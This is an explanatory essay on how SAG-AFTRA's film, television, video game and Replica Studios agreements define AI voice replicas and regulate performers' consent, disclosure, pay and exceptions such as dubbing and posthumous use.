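# Performers' union agreements on AI voice replicas as a model for consent to the use of a person's voice

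## Voice replicas and the union agreements of 2023 and after

SAG-AFTRA, the Screen Actors Guild–American Federation of Television and Radio Artists, is a US union of about 160,000 performers and media workers, including actors, announcers, singers, stunt performers and voiceover artists. Since 2023 it has negotiated contracts that set out when a company may use AI to produce speech in a performer's voice, what the company must tell the performer beforehand and what it must pay. Software can now learn a person's voice from a recording and produce sentences the person never spoke. The contracts apply to a small and unusual workforce, but their enforceable terms address a problem shared by anyone whose voice has been recorded.

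### How a model comes to speak in one person's voice

A person's voice likeness is the combination of pitch, timbre, accent, rhythm and habits of emphasis by which listeners who know the voice recognise it. A digital voice replica, or replica, is a model that produces new speech recognisable as a specific person's. One person's recordings contain too little speech to teach a model how a language sounds in general, so developers usually build a replica from a foundational voice model, or base model, which learns from many people's recordings and is not meant to reproduce any one person's voice.

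To train the model, the developer supplies transcripts with matching audio. The model predicts the audio from the text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce it. After many repetitions, often over thousands of hours of speech, the parameters encode how letters correspond to sounds, where speakers pause, how pitch rises at the end of a question, and how one voice differs from another. Many systems first predict an intermediate description of the sound, such as a chart of the energy at each frequency over time, which a second component turns into audio.

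A developer can make a base model speak in a particular person's voice by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on recordings of that person. This produces a new file, or a small add-on to the base model, with a known maker and date. Zero-shot cloning skips the extra training. The user supplies a short sample of the voice at the time of use, sometimes only a few seconds long. The model either computes a numerical summary of the voice from the sample or treats the sample as the start of a recording to be continued, then generates the new words in a matching voice without changing its parameters.

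How a voice is cloned affects what any rule about permission can control. A contract can specify who may hold a fine-tuned replica and when they must destroy it. But zero-shot cloning may leave little to hold except the voice sample, and a clip from an interview would often work just as well.

Permission for training also has to be separate from permission for deployment, which means running a finished model to produce speech. An actor might let a company add her recordings to a base model's training data but refuse to let any model imitate her. Another might record speech for fine-tuning but want to know about each role before the replica performs it. Zero-shot cloning can imitate someone whose recordings were never in the training data, so a permission limited to training would not cover it.

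### What a collective agreement does

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers that sets pay and conditions for everyone who does the work it covers. An actor hired for a job still signs an individual contract, but it is subordinate to the collective agreement.

The ranking of collective agreements above individual contracts goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *J. I. Case Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1944). The company had individual contracts with a majority of its employees and relied on them when it refused to negotiate with the union its workers had voted for. The Court ruled against the company, reasoning that an employee receives all the benefits of the collective agreement "even if on his own he would yield to less favorable terms", and that an individual contract may not waive any of them. Otherwise, an employer could get waivers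 from the people who most needed the work.

Whether a performer can negotiate better terms than the collective ones depends on how the parties write the agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court left employers and unions free to set minimum requirements that individual contracts may exceed, and SAG-AFTRA's agreements generally take this form. Scale is the union minimum rate, and the minimum for one recording session is called a session fee. A well-known actor can ask for more than scale, or for tighter limits on a replica than the union agreement requires. A newcomer who badly wants the part can give her consent, but she cannot sign away the company's duty to ask for it.

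The agreement binds the union and the companies that have signed it, and it covers performers by the work they do, whether or not they belong to the union. When the 2023 film strike ended, for instance, SAG-AFTRA (2023) told non-members that they too could return to covered jobs. A company that never signed owes performers nothing under the agreement. The voice actor Tara Strong described this gap in Aftermath's *SAG-AFTRA’s AI Voice Acting Deal Was A Powder Keg*. She said that websites offer imitations of her cartoon characters to anyone making a show, and that she has to send them cease-and-desist letters but has no prospect of finding them all.

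### Three negotiations

Around the turn of 2024 SAG-AFTRA had three separate sets of AI terms in play, and performers as well as outsiders confused them.

Two of the three were contracts with groups of employers, which go through a long approval process. *Replica Studios AMA with Zeke Alton* (2024), a set of slides from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a non-profit advocacy group, lists the steps. Members raise issues in meetings, an appointed committee of members bargains and approves a deal, the union's National Board approves it, and the membership votes. The deal is tentative until that vote, and the union's publications at that stage explain and summarise its terms. The detailed wording comes in a memorandum of agreement. A bargaining proposal is weaker evidence than either, because it records only what one side wanted.

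The first contract was with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios. The union struck on 14 July 2023, reached a tentative agreement on 8 November and suspended the strike just after midnight, 118 days after it began. According to SAG-AFTRA, the board approved the deal by 86% to 14%, and on 5 December the members ratified it by 78.33% to 21.67%, with a turnout of 38.15%. The contract ran until 30 June 2026.

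Talks on the successor to the 2023 contract opened in February 2026, paused in March while the studios negotiated with the Writers Guild, and produced a tentative deal on 2 May. Members ratified it in June with 91.42% in favour, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Only 19.25% returned a ballot, so about 18% of eligible members voted yes, compared with about 30% in 2023. Low stakes may explain some of the drop, as the Associated Press (2026) judged that a strike never seemed likely. The new contract lasts four years instead of the usual three and expires on 30 June 2030.

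Video games have their own contract, the Interactive Media Agreement (IMA), between SAG-AFTRA and major game companies. Negotiations on a new one began in October 2022 with ten companies, including Activision, Electronic Arts, Insomniac and WB Games. In September 2023 the members authorised a strike with a 98.32% yes vote, but the union did not strike until 26 July 2024. According to SAG-AFTRA, the parties had by then agreed on many issues but not on AI, because the employers would not commit in clear terms to protecting every performer under the contract. During the strike, a game company could still hire union performers by signing one of several alternative agreements that included AI protections, so some studios were working under such terms long before the large companies accepted any.

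The union suspended the game strike on 11 June 2025 after reaching a tentative deal, according to The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA Members Vote In Favor Of Deal*. Members ratified the 2025 IMA the following month by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to the union's release, *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve 2025 Interactive Video Game Agreement To Conclude Strike* (2025).

The remaining contract was with a single company, Replica Studios, which sold AI voice technology to game developers. The parties finalised the text on 20 December 2023, two weeks after the film vote. They announced it on 9 January 2024 at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas, while the IMA talks were still under way.

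### How the Replica agreement is built

Replica was a middleman that would sign the performer, make the voice and license it to game studios. Under the AMPTP contract and the IMA, by contrast, the company that makes the film or game generally employs the performer, directly or through a production company. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor who chaired the union's negotiating committee for games, told Aftermath that each licence would have to extend the performer's protections and pay terms to the studio. She added that many developers would want to use the technology themselves, without Replica, and that only a new IMA could cover them.

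According to GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members* (2024), the contract consists of a development agreement, which governs the recording and creation of the replica, and a second agreement, which governs its licensing and use in games. This division closely matches the distinction between training and deployment.

Under the development agreement, the performer records new material for at least a session fee. Replica may instead build the voice from existing recordings if it pays at least the same minimum and gets consent from the performer, or from the estate if the performer is dead. The law firm Lewis Silkin considered this one of the more controversial terms, because old recordings could reduce the need to hire actors for new ones. Paying for development does not give anyone the right to use the replica in a game. NAVA's slides label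 those fees "No Licensed use allowed", so a performer could let Replica build the voice and still turn down every studio that asked to use it.

The licensing part applies game by game. One schedule covers pre-production, when a studio uses the replica for "scratch" (placeholder) dialogue, and the other covers dialogue in the released game. If a placeholder line remains in the released game, the performer is owed more money. Kerr (2024) noted in *SAG-AFTRA says terms of controversial AI voice deal will inform future negotiations* that the contract deals separately with training a foundational model on a performer's recordings, which requires payment and has a three-year limit.

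GameSpot reported that the licences covered only linear scripted content in video games, and that lines a game generates as it runs would need a separate negotiation. The union called the agreement experimental and gave it a one-year term. It later signed with another voice company, Ethovox, which was building a foundational model. Replica has since closed, and its contract is now useful as a worked example.

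### The dispute over who approved it

SAG-AFTRA's announcement said the contract had been "approved by affected members of the union's voiceover performer community". Well-known game actors immediately asked which members had approved it. Steve Blum, one of the most credited voice actors in games, wrote that nobody he knew of had. PC Gamer's *Actors' union SAG-AFTRA announces 'ethical AI' agreement with Replica* named seven more performers who reacted similarly, including Elias Toufexis, the lead voice of the Deus Ex games, and described its list as abridged. Veronica Taylor, known for Pokémon, asked how the deal had gone through without a vote, according to BBC's *Gaming voice actors blindsided by 'garbage' union AI deal*. Sunil Malhotra said he had spent half of 2023 on strike to keep his profession alive, not to "shop around my AI replica".

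Several actors were angry because they thought at first that the union had settled the IMA for the whole industry, a misunderstanding that the wording of the announcement did little to prevent. Others objected to the deal even as a contract with one company. Allegra Clark, who has voiced characters in Apex Legends and Genshin Impact, complained that the union's leadership had approved it during the IMA talks, while game performers were working under a contract that had expired more than a year before.

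The union responded by publishing the full contract, a summary and answers to questions, and by holding a town hall. In the answers, which Kerr quoted at length, the union said that its Interactive Media Negotiating Committee, made up of actors who regularly work in games, had negotiated the agreement and approved it unanimously. Committee members had helped set the minimum terms and had questioned Replica's chief executive. The agreement then needed approval from the Executive Committee, which consists of ten national officers and fourteen board members. SAG-AFTRA's constitution lists the approval of "single employer collective bargaining agreements" among that committee's powers.

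That settles the question of authority in the union's favour, but the rest of its reply is less convincing. The union also said that it never sends single-employer agreements to a referendum, yet according to NAVA's slides, its agreement with Netflix went to one after a specially appointed committee of members had negotiated it. A vote on the Replica agreement would therefore have been unusual but not unprecedented. The negotiating committee for games had about thirteen members, far fewer than most readers would have understood by "affected members".

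The vote mattered partly because one actor's consent affects another actor's work, even though the contract enrolled nobody and each performer remained free to refuse Replica. If a studio can license a replica for background chatter and minor characters, it has less reason to hire the beginners who usually start in those roles, and they lose the work whether or not they sign anything. Caroline Kwan, an actor and union member, doubted that performers were really free to refuse. She told Aftermath that most actors lack the leverage to turn down a replica because they fear losing that job and later ones.

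The union did not claim to have removed that pressure. It argued that foreign and non-union companies were already setting worse terms, and that some members wanted the income. It also used the contract in its dealings with the large game companies, calling it "a concrete act of compliance" with the transparency, consent and compensation it was seeking in the IMA. However, the contract includes a clause stating that it does not set a precedent. Six months later those companies had still not agreed to the union's AI terms, and the game performers went on strike.

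## Which synthetic voices the agreements cover

More than seven months into the game strike, SAG-AFTRA and the companies still could not agree on what counted as a replica. Every duty in the AI terms depends on that definition. A studio must ask the performer's permission and pay her if its synthetic voice qualifies as a replica, but may owe her nothing under the contract if the voice falls just outside the definition.

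The Replica Studios agreement used a simple definition: a model trained on specific individuals, with vocal characteristics that stay "consistent and recognizable". That suited Replica's business, but film studios and game companies can also get a voice from their years of recorded dialogue, from interviews online, or by typing a description into a general-purpose model. Their contracts have longer definitions to cover these other sources, but those definitions also have more gaps.

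### Replicas in film and television

The 2023 film and television contract defines two kinds of replica for principal performers (actors other than background extras). SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, describes an employment-based digital replica as one created in connection with the performer's job on a film or show. An independently created digital replica, or ICDR, is not created in connection with such a job, and the producer uses it in a film on which the performer is not otherwise working. It might be one that the performer owns and licenses out. A replica that a studio makes for one film remains employment-based even if the studio wants to use it in another. Both definitions include voice as well as likeness, and the union confirmed that they apply to voice actors.

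The final wording, in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), adds a test based on what the audience perceives. A producer "uses" an employment-based replica when the result is intended to give, and does give, "the clear impression" that the performer actually provided the image or sound. The test therefore excludes poor imitations that nobody takes for the actor and unintended resemblances. A footnote also exempts scenes in which the performer "is not recognizable (e.g., a masked character)", because producers have customarily used digital technology for them. This exemption covers only the use of a replica, so a studio still needs the actor's consent if it wants her to come in and help make one.

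The 2023 terms left some doubt about replicas that a studio makes without the actor's help. Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV Theatrical Contract* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists the performer's participation as an element of the employment-based category. Suppose a studio instead trained a model on dialogue it had already recorded on set. The result could hardly be an ICDR, because that category is for films that did not employ the performer. The studio might therefore have argued that it fit neither category. The union seems to have read the contract more broadly, since it told performers in its bulletin only that they "might be asked to participate".

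The 2026 contract settles the point in the union's favour by treating a replica made without the performer's physical participation as employment-based, with all the protections that follow. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the rule as it stood before members ratified the deal. Its example is a visual replica built from the film's own photography, without a scan. The same rule should cover a voice model fine-tuned on ordinary production dialogue, which needs even less participation from the actor.

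### Identification or attribution

In video games, the union and the employers disagreed about what evidence should connect a synthetic voice with a performer. According to a chart SAG-AFTRA issued on 11 March 2025, the employers proposed that a vocal digital replica must be "objectively identifiable as that specific Performer (including in the role of a character)". The union proposed "readily identifiable as or attributable to" the performer, and would have allowed attribution through contracts or other regular business records. The employers' test relies on comparing the output with the performer's voice, whereas the union's could also be met by checking whose recordings the company had used.

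The union explained that its members "mostly perform characters that are not identifiable as us". An actor might voice an elderly wizard and two goblins in the same game. If the studio cloned one of the goblin voices, players might not be able to identify her, but her employment contract would show whose voice it was. Without such records, the union argued, the employer would decide for itself whether a voice was recognisable. The union added that its Animation Agreement already used the records standard.

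The chart is the union's account and gives little of the employers' reasoning. One plausible objection is that attribution reaches too far, because it would protect a performer even when the new voice uses nothing the public associates with her. That objection has force if the rule is meant to protect a person's identity, since a goblin whose voice nobody can recognize does her little harm. But if the rule is meant to stop employers from using an actor's past work to avoid hiring her again, the goblin is a central case, and the union was right to want the records. Keeping those records should not have been a great burden for voice work. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025), the employers claimed to lose track of performances during development, except for voice and for visual performance in cinematics (the scripted film-like scenes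 in a game).

By 2 May the union had given up attribution and accepted "objective identifiability". In return it sought a fallback clause under which anyone who intentionally used generative AI to produce performances identifiable as a specific performer's would be treated as having made a replica, whatever the method. The employers left that clause out of their final offer of 9 May, which the union published as SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), but they acknowledged that the AI terms "do not address all possible forms of digital replicas" and promised to obey applicable law on the rest.

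The contract in force uses the employers' wording, "objectively identifiable." Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the contract, identifies output that meets this description as a key trigger for consent and payment. The firm found no clear definition of the phrase and expected producers and the union to argue about it.

### Outside recordings and prompts in games

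The union did better on recordings made before the new contract or outside game work. In March the employers had offered to protect only work recorded after the contract took effect, which would have left out earlier games and anything on YouTube. By May they had agreed to cover replicas made from game work under the IMA, whenever it was recorded, and to treat replicas from other sources as ICDRs. Performers have weaker rights over ICDRs, and their pay for most uses is freely negotiated.

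According to Davis+Gilbert, an ICDR under the final contract is made either from performances outside the IMA, such as a podcast interview, or by prompting a generative AI tool with the performer's name. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, written after the full text became available, calls the outside recordings "non-union material". That description is slightly too narrow if the final text follows the employers' offer, which would also count a film made under another SAG-AFTRA contract as an outside source.

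The recordings may be non-union, but the performer must have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract within the previous three years. The ICDR terms do not cover a podcaster who has never worked under one, or an actor whose last union job was four years ago.

Many replicas will be made from a mix of sources. The employers' May offer classified them by what they were "primarily" made from, so a studio could have put a fair amount of game dialogue into a replica and still called it an ICDR. Davis+Gilbert report that the final contract is stricter, with even "de minimis" (trivially small) use of IMA recordings moving the replica into the better-protected category. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, however, still describe vocal replicas as "created primarily" from covered work. A replica with a tenth of its audio from a covered game could be classified differently under these two descriptions.

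The rule on prompts is narrower. In March the union wanted companies to get consent before prompting a system with the name of a character uniquely associated with a performer. The employers would agree to require consent only for prompts that used the performer's own name, and both law firms describe the final rule that way. Game studios own their characters and have good reason to prompt with those names. In May the union complained that a studio could prompt with a character's name, get a voice that "comes out expressing as you", and avoid the contract entirely.

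### Four test cases

The table shows how the definitions apply to four kinds of synthetic voice, counting ICDRs as replicas. The results for film and games are interpretations of the wording, and an arbitrator could interpret it differently.

| Synthetic voice | Replica Studios | Film and television | 2025 IMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of an actor's natural voice | Replica | Replica | Replica, subject to work history for ICDRs |
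| Clone of a character voice | Replica if recognisable | Replica if audiences recognise the actor | Replica if identifiable as the actor in that role |
| Blend of several actors | Unclear | Probably a synthetic | Probably not a replica |
| Unintended soundalike | Not a replica | Not a replica | Not a replica |

The film contract's definitions do not depend on how the software works, so they should cover a zero-shot clone of a performer's natural voice as readily as one made with a fine-tuned model. The Replica Studios wording fits zero-shot cloning less well because its test depends on training.

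The employers' May offer for games also failed to cover a voice clone that a studio makes from a podcast while the actor is working on its game. The clone is not a vocal digital replica, because it does not come primarily from work under the Interactive Media Agreement, and it is not an independently created digital replica, because the actor has a job on that game. The union's fallback clause would have made it a vocal digital replica. The de minimis rule in the final contract helps her only if the studio also uses some of her game recordings.

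Whether the agreements cover a character voice depends largely on who must be able to identify the actor. Fans of Deus Ex would connect a clone of its hero's voice with Elias Toufexis, so the words "including in the role of a character" protect him. They do little for actors in minor roles. The IMA does not specify whether the listener is a casual player, a colleague of the actor or an expert with the original recordings. An arbitrator who allowed a side-by-side comparison could restore some of the protection the union lost when it gave up attribution, although neither people nor software can always match a cloned voice to its source correctly. In film, the masked-character footnote raises a similar problem, since a famous voice behind a mask is arguably still recognisable but a creature's growl may not be.

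Performers have less protection when a company blends their voices. According to the union's March chart, the employers confirmed that "specific Principal Performer" meant a one-to-one relationship between a character and an actor, so a voice made from several people might not qualify. The replica must also come "primarily" from the performer's own recordings, and no one supplies most of an even three-way blend. The union at first wanted companies to disclose blending when they asked for consent, but it left that requirement out of its May counter-proposal.

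The 2023 film contract protects faces against blending better than it protects voices. A producer needs a performer's consent if they prompt a generative system with her name and a facial feature, and the result has a recognisable feature of hers. In the contract's example, a producer who combines one performer's eyes with another's mouth needs consent from both. The contract lists only eyes, nose, mouth and ears as features, and an actor whose voice is blended in a similar way has no equivalent right.

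A studio might ask a base model for a tired, gravelly detective and unintentionally get a voice close to a working actor's. In film, the voice is not a replica because the studio did not intend to copy her. It may not count as a synthetic either, because a synthetic must not be recognisable as a real performer. In games, it is not a replica, however close the match, because the studio used neither her recordings nor her name. The union's fallback clause would not have helped here, as it applied only to intentional copies. It would have helped against a studio that described an actor's voice in careful detail without naming her, provided the union could prove that the studio meant to copy her.

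### Ordinary audio processing

Sound editors routinely alter voices, and a broad AI clause could have required a performer's signed consent even for removing a hiss. By March 2025 the game negotiators had tentatively agreed on a list of exempt "Processing Practices", including noise reduction, changes of timing, pitch and tone, and the layering or stitching together of recordings. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz confirm that the final contract excludes such practices, along with "traditional AI" built for specific functions such as character animation. Mixing two actors' recorded roars into one monster's voice is therefore ordinary editing, but training a model on both actors to produce new roars raises the blending problem again.

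The exemption that lets studios adjust pitch without consent is easier to abuse when combined with the identifiability test. A studio could generate lines with a replica and then shift the pitch until nobody recognised the actor. Davis+Gilbert conclude that output which is not objectively identifiable once it is in the game appears to be exempt. An attribution rule would have covered this case, because the company's records would still show whose voice it started with.

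The film exemption in the 2023 text covers changes to words as well as to noise and pitch. It allows "an adjustment in dialogue or narration", changes needed to sell a film in a particular market, and alteration of the performer's voice to a foreign language. For example, a producer could cut dialogue about a plane crash from an airline version without the actor's permission. The 2026 agreement narrows the exemption. According to the Association of Talent Agents, producers will need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica, starting with films that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027.

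### Voices that imitate nobody

The 2023 film contract defined a "synthetic performer" as a digital asset that appears to be a real performer but is not recognisable as any identifiable one. The definition excludes replicas, characters voiced by a natural person, and roles for which a human performer was hired. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) states that a digital character with a live actor's voice is therefore not a synthetic performer. The producer must notify the union and bargain with it only for human roles, so a generated voice for a talking dragon probably falls outside this duty.

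The 2026 agreement shortens the name to "Synthetic" and adds a test. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, the test is in a memorandum of understanding, in which producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* gives the example of Tilly Norwood, a much-publicised AI actress whose producers would have to prove that she met the test.

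The summary does not define "significant additional value". A producer might claim that novelty, publicity or a performer who never tires adds such value, and "do not intend" is weaker than "will not". The union relies on bargaining and arbitration to address this. Producers must follow a strict schedule for notice and talks, and if they break the commitments, the union can seek damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned. This approach is reasonable, since arbitrators often have to interpret vague terms, but until one rules on the phrase, nobody can be sure how much value it requires. The words "to the motion picture" should help the union, because lower wages benefit the producer's budget more obviously than the film.

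The agreement also counts digital replication as human performance for this purpose, so producers must show what a synthetic adds beyond a replica. This is hard to show for a voice, because a licensed replica can also read any line at any hour, which leaves an invented voice with few advantages. But a producer could also satisfy the stated preference for human performance by using a replica, without ever bringing an actor into the studio.

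Neither law firm's account of the final games contract includes a comparable test. The union told members in March 2025 that it had made "a very large accommodation" by not trying to restrict AI characters with no verifiable connection to existing performers. In return, it wanted a list of those characters within 90 days of the end of production so it could measure the effect on hiring. The employers' final offer left out the list and kept only a sentence acknowledging that generative AI could affect performers' employment.

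## How a performer's consent is obtained and limited

When a synthetic voice counts as a replica, the company usually needs the performer's consent, and the contracts regulate how it asks for that consent and what the consent covers. Producers also sought such permission before 2023, often through fine print that gave them the performer's "simulated likeness and voice". SAG-AFTRA has long considered those clauses void because it believes employers must bargain with the union over replicas. But according to its *FAQs on AI*, a set of answers to members about the 2023 film deal, no arbitrator had ruled on that view.

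The producer, not the performer, owns an employment-based replica, because the film contract gives the producer all the material that comes out of her work on the film, including a model of her voice. The union negotiated the consent requirement as a limit on how the producer can use that property. It compares the requirement to the rule that a producer must get an actor's permission, and pay her, before reusing clips of her. Where the contract makes an exception to the consent requirement, the producer can use the replica because it owns it, and the performer has little else in the contract to rely on.

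### Notice and disclosure

Under the 2023 film contract, a producer can no longer scan a performer for a replica without warning. The producer must get her consent and give her at least 48 hours' notice. If it hires her less than 48 hours before the scan, it must ask for her consent when it hires her.

The 48-hour notice rule works better for body scans than for voice replicas because the 48 hours count back from the actor's scan appointment. A studio that builds a voice replica from existing dialogue needs no appointment, so although the 2026 film deal covers such replicas, the notice period has no obvious starting point. The notice requirement in SAG-AFTRA's 2025 advertising contracts applies more broadly. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), producers of commercials must give 48 hours' notice before services for either creating or using a replica.

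For voice work, then, more depends on the description that comes with the request. The film contract requires a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, and California law now has similar wording. When members asked whether "reasonably" would let producers be vague, the union replied that there was enough legal precedent for an arbitrator to insist on a specific description. Carter, in *SAG-AFTRA Strike 2023 Summary of Agreed Terms*, a set of slides from the production side, instead lists the phrase among the contract's "deliberate / acknowledged grey areas". Carter's reading is more convincing. "The villain in a science fiction series" is specific in a sense, but it leaves out nearly everything an actor might object to. An actor who finds a description too vague can ask the union to step in, but she would be starting a dispute with a new employer days before filming.

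Under the Replica Studios agreement, a performer must be told before each licence who the licensee is, what the project is, whether a union contract covers it, how large the role is, whether it involves sensitive content, and whether the voice will appear in advertising. Any of these facts could affect whether she consents. For instance, SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to act in non-union productions, so a member would want to know if her replica would appear in one. An actor might also license her voice for a small role but want to play a lead herself.

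The 2025 IMA also lists what the consent must specify. Davis+Gilbert report that this includes whether the game is based on existing intellectual property, whether the performer is reprising a role, and whether the replica will be used for real-time generation. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech Technology*, which describes the union's summary of the tentative deal, adds the genre, the size of the role, and any sexual content, violence or slurs. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz found the final text consistent with that summary.

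Game companies are secretive about unreleased games, and their final offer of May 2025 limited what they had to tell performers. For ICDRs, SAG-AFTRA's copy of the offer lists the game's code name but not its title, and sorts all games into four groups of genres, such as "fighting/shooter". The employer had to disclose these details only as far as it knew them, and could require the performer to keep them confidential. A performer could therefore consent to a replica in a game whose name she did not know. Game actors often accept ordinary recording work on similar terms, but in the booth they can object when they reach a line they dislike, which they cannot do when a replica is used.

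### The separate signature

Performers can easily miss a disclosure deep in a long contract, so the film agreement requires "clear and conspicuous" consent. The union explains this as wording that a reader can reasonably understand and that draws attention to its importance. A producer can put the consent in a rider (an attached page of extra terms) or in bold or capital letters in the main contract. The performer must also sign or initial it separately, since a signature on the employment contract as a whole does not count.

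The final games contract follows the same approach. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describe the consent as either a separate document or a specifically signed rider. In advertising, SAG-AFTRA and the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for the industry, drafted a standard rider, but it was not ready when the 2025 contract began, according to Mondaq's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract*. Davis+Gilbert explain that one part of the rider covers the use of an existing replica and another covers the authorisation of particular commercials. The producer must list and describe each intended use in a table. The performer can request a copy of the finished commercial, which lets her compare it with what she signed.

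### What the signature permits

A film producer must ask for consent again before using the replica in a different project or in a way the performer did not agree to. Under the union's contract for independent games, performers also grant consent "on a per-project basis at the time of use", according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Interactive*. Consent to a replica does not extend to training a general speech model, which is a separate issue that the 2023 film contract did not settle.

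At the start of a television series, a studio may still ask for consent covering many episodes, provided it identifies each one and gives a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do in it. If the writers change those plans, the studio needs consent for the changes. Few writers' rooms know the details of later episodes that early, so in practice the need for a specific description should limit advance consent quite tightly.

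The Replica agreement is stricter. A performer must consent to each licence separately and cannot consent to a whole category such as "video games". The difference reflects Replica's position as a middleman. Even a film studio that asks for too much wants the voice for its own productions, but a voice company with blanket consent could choose which of its many customers got the performer's voice. SAG-AFTRA applied the same reasoning to audio advertising. Its addendum with Narrativ, a platform for making audio advertisements, requires the performer's informed consent for every brand that uses her replica (SAG-AFTRA, 2024).

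The film contract's most contested exception lets a producer change a performance without consent if the picture or soundtrack stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Some members feared that companies without actors' interests at heart would decide what this covered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). The word "scripted" gave them good reason to worry, because a producer could film a scene in March, have a writer revise it in July, use a replica to speak the new lines and argue that the result was as scripted. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 deal counts only a script that the performer received by the last day she performed the scene, which rules out the July version. The game companies' May 2025 offer had the same exception but didn't limit which script counted.

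Two other 2026 terms restrict what producers can do with recordings and replicas. A producer may use an audition recording only for casting, so it should not be able to train a voice model on the tapes of actors it turned down, which would otherwise be a large source of clean speech. A producer also may not use a child performer's replica to depict the child nude or in simulated sex. The agents' summary presents this as a flat prohibition, so a parent's consent would presumably not lift it.

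### A sequel, an advertisement and a chatbot

Suppose an actor agrees to a replica of her voice for a pirate game in which she plays the ship's navigator. The game sells well, and the studio now wants to use the navigator in a sequel, in an advertisement, and as a chatbot inside the original game.

If Replica Studios had made the replica, the sequel would need a new licence. Replica would have to give her the full list of disclosures again, and she could refuse, even though the studio and the character were the same. Her original consent would cover an advertisement for the game only if the request had disclosed that use. The agreement would not cover an advertisement for a brand of rum, because its licences were for video games. The chatbot would need separate bargaining, because the agreement bars procedurally generated dialogue without it. Nobody could tell her in advance what the chatbot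 would say, as they could with a script.

Suppose instead that the studio works under the 2025 IMA and built the replica from her recording sessions. It needs fresh consent for the sequel, and for most games it cannot obtain that consent when it first hires her. The exception is a game that the studio specifically identified as part of a franchise when it hired her. It could then ask for consent covering the whole series, with a reasonably specific description of the planned use. Slator says such a description might include the type of character, the context, the dialogue and the gameplay. The studio could therefore already have her signed consent if it planned the series from the start, but it should have to ask her if it decided on the sequel later.

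A performer who consents to the use of her voice replica across a whole game franchise might still keep some control. The employers' May offer made such consent subject to an agreement on pay for each game. If the final terms work that way, she can delay a sequel by rejecting the fee, unless the first contract already sets a fee for every game.

Davis+Gilbert report that the studio also needs no consent to use her replica in pre-production material for a franchise in which it has already engaged her. It is not allowed to release those lines, but it could have a draft of an entire sequel in her voice before it asks for her consent.

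Under the May offer, the contract's existing rules would still cover trailers and promotions for the game itself. An advertisement for rum would fall under the Commercials Contract, whose rider must list and describe it.

The IMA differs most from the Replica terms in how it treats the chatbot. A studio may use a replica for real-time generation if it discloses this in the consent, and the contract sets a minimum rate for that use. If the original consent for the navigator did not mention real-time generation, the studio must ask for consent again. According to Slator, consent lapses automatically once the use no longer matches the description.

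A truthful description of a chatbot can still leave out what matters most to the performer. The May offer's list for ICDRs covered whether the work required profanity, sexual or violent content, or racial slurs. The role of a friendly navigator requires none of these, but a player may be able to get the chatbot to produce all of them. The performer is in effect consenting to whatever the studio's filters fail to block, as well as to the character. Because the IMA sets only minimum terms, she can try to negotiate a list of forbidden subjects, though an actor in a minor role may not succeed.

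Under the IMA, a studio does not need to get the performer's consent for an ICDR supplied by a third party she has authorised to provide it, such as a licensing platform. Her contract with the platform then determines what she agreed to. A platform bound by terms like Replica's would have to ask her about each game. A non-union platform might have her agree once, on joining, that any customer can use her voice, and a studio could argue that this was enough authorisation.

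### Death and free speech

Consent under the IMA survives the performer's death unless she limited it when she gave it. If she dies before the company asks, the company needs permission from her authorised representative, usually her estate, or from SAG-AFTRA if it cannot identify or find one. The 2023 film contract gives the union the same role. When some members asked why the union should have any say over a dead performer's voice, it answered that the clause adds protection because the law does little to protect a dead person's likeness in creative works. The union also said it would first make sure the producer had exhausted every reasonable way of finding a representative, and it planned a system for members to leave instructions.

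Per-project consent makes the survival rule less alarming, because an actor who approved a replica for one film leaves behind permission only for that film. Consent for a franchise can last much longer after her death, and a studio could keep generating new lines in her voice for a real-time character for as long as it runs the game. Performers can prevent this by adding an end date, but few people think about their death when they sign on to a game.

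Companies do not need consent for some uses of an ICDR that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee, would protect. The film and game contracts both mention comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, docudramas and historical or biographical works. For example, a producer could recreate a dead comedian's voice from old television interviews for a film about his life. The union stressed that in film the exception does not apply to employment-based replicas, so a studio cannot reuse a replica it made for an actor's earlier job in a parody without the actor's consent.

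The exception is reasonable because filmmakers have always been free to hire an impersonator for a biographical film, and the union could hardly expect them to give that up. But audiences know that an impersonator is acting, whereas they may mistake a good replica for the real person. The wording also depends on what the Constitution "would" protect, and courts have rarely applied it to cloned voices. The producer must first judge whether a use is protected, and the performer or her estate can challenge that judgment only after learning of the use.

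### Dubbing

In a conventional dub, another actor records the dialogue in the new language. A replica can make the original actor appear to speak fluent Japanese. The 2023 film contract let producers do this without the actor's consent. When members asked why, the union replied that its older agreements already permitted dubbing and that the exception followed standard practice. This defence was weak because standard dubbing had not used the original actor's voice.

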